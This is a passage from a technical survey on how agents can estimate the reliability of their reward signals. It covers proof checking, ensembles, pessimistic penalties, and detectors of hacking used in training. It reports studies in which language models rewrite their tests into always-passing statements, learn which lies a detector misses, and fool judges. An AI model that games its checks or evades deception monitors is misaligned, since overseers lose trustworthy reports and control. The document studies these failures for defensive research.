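Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from leaving out bad labels, so targeting alone may not explain the result. The method in the fourth row uses the true value of each label, which no real method could know, yet it did no better than random choice on the smallest model. CARE also discards doubtful majority answers, while the random method learns from all of them. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on the labels they had bought, those methods improved.

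CARE's reliability estimate is less circular than a vote because its networks learn from true labels. But it requests labels only for problems where its confidence is low. When it has high confidence in a wrong majority answer, it keeps that answer without checking it, so the labels it collects can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Using part of the labeling budget to check a random sample of high-confidence answers would provide that estimate.

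### Letting a proof checker decide

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the model's answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer among the model's attempts and tries to prove it in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a computer can verify. If the proof succeeds, attempts with that answer get a reward of 1. If it fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining ones, so the model can still learn from the question. Each question needs only one call to the checker.

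Across nine tests of mathematics, programming and general abilities, the averages were very close to those of training with true answers:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Majority vote with proof checking | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The averages hide differences between tests. With proof checking, Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on AIME 2024 than it did with true answers (13.75 versus 18.33), but higher on a test of general knowledge.

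Another comparison suggests that chance affected the results. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. This variant rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so by their own formula it is the same as plain majority voting. Yet its averages fell to 28.26, 30.55 and 34.16, below those of plain majority voting. They conclude that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up the collapse, but the gaps of up to seven points must come from chance or an unreported difference between the runs. With gaps that large, an exact match with true answers doesn't mean much, although proof checking did beat plain voting on all three models.

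The checker also makes mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model judge. Lean verifies the proof, but another program first translates the question into formal language. If that translation is wrong, a correct proof doesn't establish the answer to the original question. Such translation errors would remain even if the policy never changed.

An outside check may be useful even if it isn't very accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that adds a tool-based verifier's verdicts to a majority vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier approved were right, yet giving those answers extra weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made the results worse.

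## What errors in the estimate do to an agent that optimises

Outside checks can make a reliability estimate more accurate, but some errors will remain, and the harm they do depends on how the agent uses the estimate. If an agent only reported whether its feedback was reliable, it could be wrong one time in ten and still be useful. But an agent that seeks the highest reward tends to end up in situations where the reward is falsely high and the estimate misses the error.

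### One missed option can be enough

Suppose an agent can choose among many options. Someone has tampered with ten of them, so they show a reward of 1 but are worth 0. The best untampered option shows 0.9 and is worth 0.9. The agent has a detector that flags each tampered option with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, and never flags an untampered one. The agent discards every flagged option and picks the remaining option that shows the highest reward.

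This works only if the detector catches all ten tampered options, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Otherwise at least one false reward of 1 remains and the agent takes it, so its expected true reward is about 0.31. With a detector that catches 99% of tampered options, the probability of catching all ten is 0.90 and the expected true reward is 0.81.

An agent that picks at random among the remaining options does better, especially if there are many honest ones worth 0.9:

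| Chance of catching each tampered option | Takes the highest remaining reward | Picks at random, 1 honest option | Picks at random, 90 honest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

With 90 honest options, an agent that chooses at random without a detector earns as much as the maximising agent with the 99% detector. Quantilisation relies on the same effect.

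The maximising agent needs a better detector as the number of tampered options grows. With 100 tampered options, even the 99% detector has only a 0.37 probability of catching them all, and the expected reward falls to 0.33.

Independent errors make the detector less useful here because each miss gives the agent another chance to go wrong, whereas they make a panel of judges more useful. If all ten options had the same fault and the 90% detector caught either all of them or none, it would yield 0.81 instead of 0.31.

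### How the harm grows with search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much a longer search can exaggerate a score. In their setting, a language model writes K answers to a question, and a program selects the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. They assume that the errors in this average have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. Apart from an offset that is the same for every answer to the question, the selected answer's score then exceeds its true quality on average by at most

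√(2v · ln K)

The selected answer is worse than the best of the K answers by at most twice this amount. The limit on the exaggeration grows slowly with the number of answers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.26 for 32 answers, 0.37 for a thousand and 0.53 for a million.

That slow growth depends on the assumption about tails. Suppose one answer in a thousand gets a false extra reward of 1 and the others get none. The errors then have a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the formula gives 0.12 for a search over 1,000 answers. But such a search has a 63% chance of including at least one answer whose score is too high by 1. Afrin and Shihab warn that variance alone does not justify the bound. Rare but large errors, like the one in the shower, barely change the variance.

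### Distrust that confirms itself

A false alarm has the opposite effect, making the agent avoid the place where its estimate is wrong. Suppose a temporary fault makes the robot rate its kitchen sensor at 0.05, and the sensor then recovers. The robot now spends only one step in a hundred in the kitchen. If its designers check one randomly chosen step in a hundred, they check the kitchen about once in 10,000 steps, so the wrong rating can last a long time.

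A wrong rating of 0.95 for the shower does more damage, but the same audit would reveal it quickly because the robot is nearly always there. The designers could audit distrusted feedback separately and also require a minimum number of visits to distrusted rooms.

Even an accurate estimate can make an agent discard its most valuable feedback. Suppose a language model solves 1% of its attempts at some hard problems, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a random 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it rewards 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so a reward has a 34% chance of being correct. On easy problems, which the model solves half the time, the chance is 98%. An agent that ignores rewards that are less than 50% likely to be correct would learn nothing from its successes on the hard problems.

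It would have done better to keep these rewards. Most of them are false, but the verifier's errors are random and its J is 0.98, so together the rewards still push the model in the right direction.

Losing honest successes may also encourage hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. At first, the models often rewrote the tests but earned no reward, because their programs couldn't pass the new tests either. After about ten steps, they switched to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with simple print statements that always passed, and this became their main strategy.

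To find out whether a shortage of honest rewards caused the return to hacking, Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers, out of the 256 answers produced at each step, could contribute to the update. The lower they set the limit, from 50 down to 10, the sooner both models returned to hacking. When they used easier problems without a limit, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, earned enough honest reward that it never returned to hacking. A detector with many false alarms could have the same effect as the limit, since it removes honest rewards that compete with the false ones.

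### Filters, weights and penalties

An agent can use a reliability estimate as a *hard filter*, ignoring feedback rated below a threshold, or as a *soft weight*, giving doubtful feedback less weight. It can also subtract a *pessimistic penalty* that grows with its doubt. Suppose the robot assigns a reliability of 0.2 to the shower reading of 1 and 0.9 to the kitchen reading of 0.7. When a reading is false, the robot expects a true reward of 0.3.

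| Rule | Value of the shower | Value of the kitchen | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every reading | 1 | 0.7 | Shower |
| Ignore readings with a reliability below 0.5 | – | 0.7 | Kitchen |
| Learn more slowly from doubtful readings | 1 in the long run | 0.7 | Shower |
| Average the reading with 0.3, weighted by reliability | 0.44 | 0.66 | Kitchen |
| Subtract 0.5 × (1 − reliability) | 0.60 | 0.65 | Kitchen |

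The third rule fails because it changes only the speed of learning. A standard update with learning rate η and weight w is

new value = old value + η · w · (reading − old value)

The robot's value estimate stops changing only when it equals the reading, whatever the weight is. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight of w = 0.2, a robot that starts at 0 values the shower at 0.98 after 200 visits. A low weight helps if the robot also has more reliable readings about the same state, because those then count for more, but it has none in the shower.

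None of these rules can correct a confident mistake. If the robot wrongly rates the shower's reliability at 0.95, the shower's value is between 0.96 and 1 under every rule, and the robot goes there. The penalty also has to be large enough to keep the robot away from the shower. With a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the value is 0.80 for the shower and 0.675 for the alternative, so the robot chooses the shower even though its reliability estimate is right.

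Soft weights are more useful when several answers compete, as in majority-vote training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes the method, mentioned in the last section, that adds a tool-based verifier's verdicts to the vote. A small language model turns each attempt at a mathematics problem into a short program and runs it. If the output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt gets extra votes. Two invented questions show how this differs from a hard filter:

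| Answer | Attempts | Approved attempts | Votes if approved attempts count five times | Votes if only approved attempts count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right answer | 6 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Question 1, wrong answer | 10 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Question 2, right answer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Question 2, wrong answer | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Both rules correct the majority's mistake on the first question. On the second, the hard filter lets one mistaken approval outweigh twenty right answers, which may explain why it made the results worse.

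Most of the answers the verifier approved were wrong, but its approval can still be informative if an even smaller share of all the answers is right. A small Qwen model scored 15.8 on the AIME 2024 competition with plain majority voting, and 20.8 when each approved attempt counted as five votes. Counting each as two votes worked almost as well. Soft weights like these still need a minimally competent verifier, since one that could barely write programs made the labels less stable than plain voting did.

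Penalties usually come from disagreement among several reward models. A *reward model* is a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict how good a new answer is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that three common ways to combine such models are versions of a single formula. If the reward r of an answer is uncertain, its pessimistic value is

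−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)]

One can think of an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards and incurs a penalty, weighted by β, for doing so. When β is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing and the value is close to the average of the models' scores. When β is near zero, the value is close to the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), so the amount subtracted from the mean is proportional to the variance.

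Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a 1 and two give it a 0:

| Price β | Pessimistic value | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the value below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues consider this excessive, but they still recommend the variance penalty as a default because a small group of models provides little information about the shape of the uncertainty. With five models, even the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%.

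If all ten models give the answer a 1, its value is 1 however large the penalty's weight, because the formula can only penalise uncertainty that makes the scores differ.

### Errors that every judge shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well *ensembles* (groups) of reward models protect against reward hacking. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting points and the sample of text they saw. For each task and model size, they made five reward models from each language model, 25 in all.

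The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when a language model was trained to score well on one of them, the others' scores for its answers increasingly diverged. An ensemble could therefore catch some errors that a single model missed. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a starting point, and 90% with five that didn't.

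But the ensembles failed against habits that all their members scored highly. Training a chat assistant with an ensemble raised the share of answers in list form to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, they instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

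Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close decisions, but the ensemble can be too confident about examples far from its training data. Optimisation moves a language model's answers far from that data, where all the reward models may make the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple formula for the problem. Write the error of judge j as c + u_j, where c is an error that all the judges share on a given answer and u_j is the judge's own independent error. For J judges (J here is a number of judges, not Youden's index),

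variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

In the first formula, adding judges can't reduce the variance below Var(c), which is another way to state the limit on a panel's effective votes. The judges would disagree just as much if c were zero, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nothing else in the scores reveals the shared error, because raising the true quality of some answers and lowering the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as in the mirror-image house, with a panel of judges in place of the sensor. An outside measure of quality can resolve it, but random error in that measure is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges. A second outside measure, with errors unrelated to the first's, makes it possible to tell them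 apart. On real mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had only 80 pairs of answers for this calculation, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000.

Their comparison of ways to combine judges gave more encouraging, though modest, results. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems. Averaging the scores of five judges selected a right answer for 10% of the problems. Taking the lowest score or subtracting an uncertainty penalty selected one for 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all possible panels, five judges selected a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often on average than one judge did, and they reduced the exaggeration of scores more clearly.

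### Putting a detector into training

Wu and Tang used a detector to change the rewards in their experiment with rewritable tests. They wrote pairs of similar sentences in which one speaker takes a shortcut and the other doesn't, none of them about programming. The average difference between a model's activations for the two kinds of sentence gave them a "shortcut" direction, and an answer gets a high score if its activations point that way. For an answer whose score is z standard deviations above the average of its group, with z > 0, the reward becomes

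reward × (1 − α · s(z)), with s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Answers with a below-average score keep their full reward. After training, Wu and Tang measured how often the models rewrote the tests when they could, and what share of new problems they solved when they couldn't:

| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
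|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Remove the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtract α · z from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiply the reward as above | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

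Wu and Tang set α to 2, so the multiplication they call a discount turns a positive reward negative for any answer with an above-average score, because s(z) is above one half whenever z is positive. A successful hack earned 3.5. At z = 1, multiplication changes this to −1.6, while subtraction leaves 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for a program that runs but fails its tests. With α = 1, multiplication would leave 0.94, also more than 0.5. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, while raising it further made little difference.

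The rule should also raise many false alarms. In a group without hacks, about half of the honest answers would score above average and lose their reward. Yet in training without access to the tests, the rule lowered the share of problems that Phi-4-mini solved only from 15.2% to 15.0%. If the false alarms fell roughly at random on right and wrong answers, they would mainly have slowed learning.

The judge in the table was Claude Haiku 4.5. Wu and Tang asked it only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluation, without describing the exploit. The judge achieved most of the reduction in hacking, which means much of the benefit doesn't require access to the model's activations.

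The effect of penalties can also carry over to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected hacks reduced the hack rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38% to 15% on one set of unfamiliar programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. These penalties required some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether the model had hacked, which an agent on its own would not have.

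A different approach is to repair the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Half of the training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Li and colleagues then trained the judge on short strings they knew could fool it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets and reduced the average number of false positives from 655 to 42.

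However, a fresh search found new strings that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. The models in training had not found these strings, but a longer search or a more capable model might. A hardened judge is like the detector with ten tampered options, except that nobody knows how many such strings exist.

### Does the hacking stop, or only its detection?

A model that trains against a detector can stop cheating or learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. Wu and Tang counted rewritten tests directly instead of relying on shortcut scores, so the reduction in that kind of hacking was real, but their count doesn't rule out other kinds.

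Cundy and Gleave studied the question with a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. In their simulated labels, a truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, so lying remained the best strategy for any model that could avoid detection.

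If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This is more than the truth only if t is below one third, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would pass should become honest at any higher catch rate. In training with GRPO, however, models lied in more than 85% of answers when the catch rate was below about 70%. They had learned which lies the detector missed. The results of three runs were:

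| Training method | Share of lies caught by the training detector | Share of answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs. The model doesn't try out its own answers during training, so it has less chance to discover which ones pass. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than a quarter of their answers at realistic catch rates.

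The third influence was the penalty for moving away from the mostly honest starting model. With a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while a weak one produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the weakest penalties, the model used nearly the same evasive template for every question. The penalty mattered much less with a catch rate of about 90%, probably because the reward model had too few examples of successful lies to learn from.

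The lies were still partly detectable. Many lies from the model trained with the weak detector scored below the detector's alarm threshold but above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. However, a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying, because it gave the model being trained better information about which lies would succeed.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that models can also learn to evade deception detectors in a more realistic programming task, where they cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Similarly, the agent that learned to move its feedback blocks a little at a time evaded a detector that had at first caught every case.

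A model has less opportunity to adapt if designers use the detector only on data they have already collected. In *Countdown-Code*, removing every example of hacking from the data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout the later training. Wang and colleagues similarly used gradient fingerprints to select answers for further training. Some hacks that the detector misses will remain in the data, but the model can't use the detector's results to search for more.

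Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This works only if the two detectors don't share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate "gold" judge, winning 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test.
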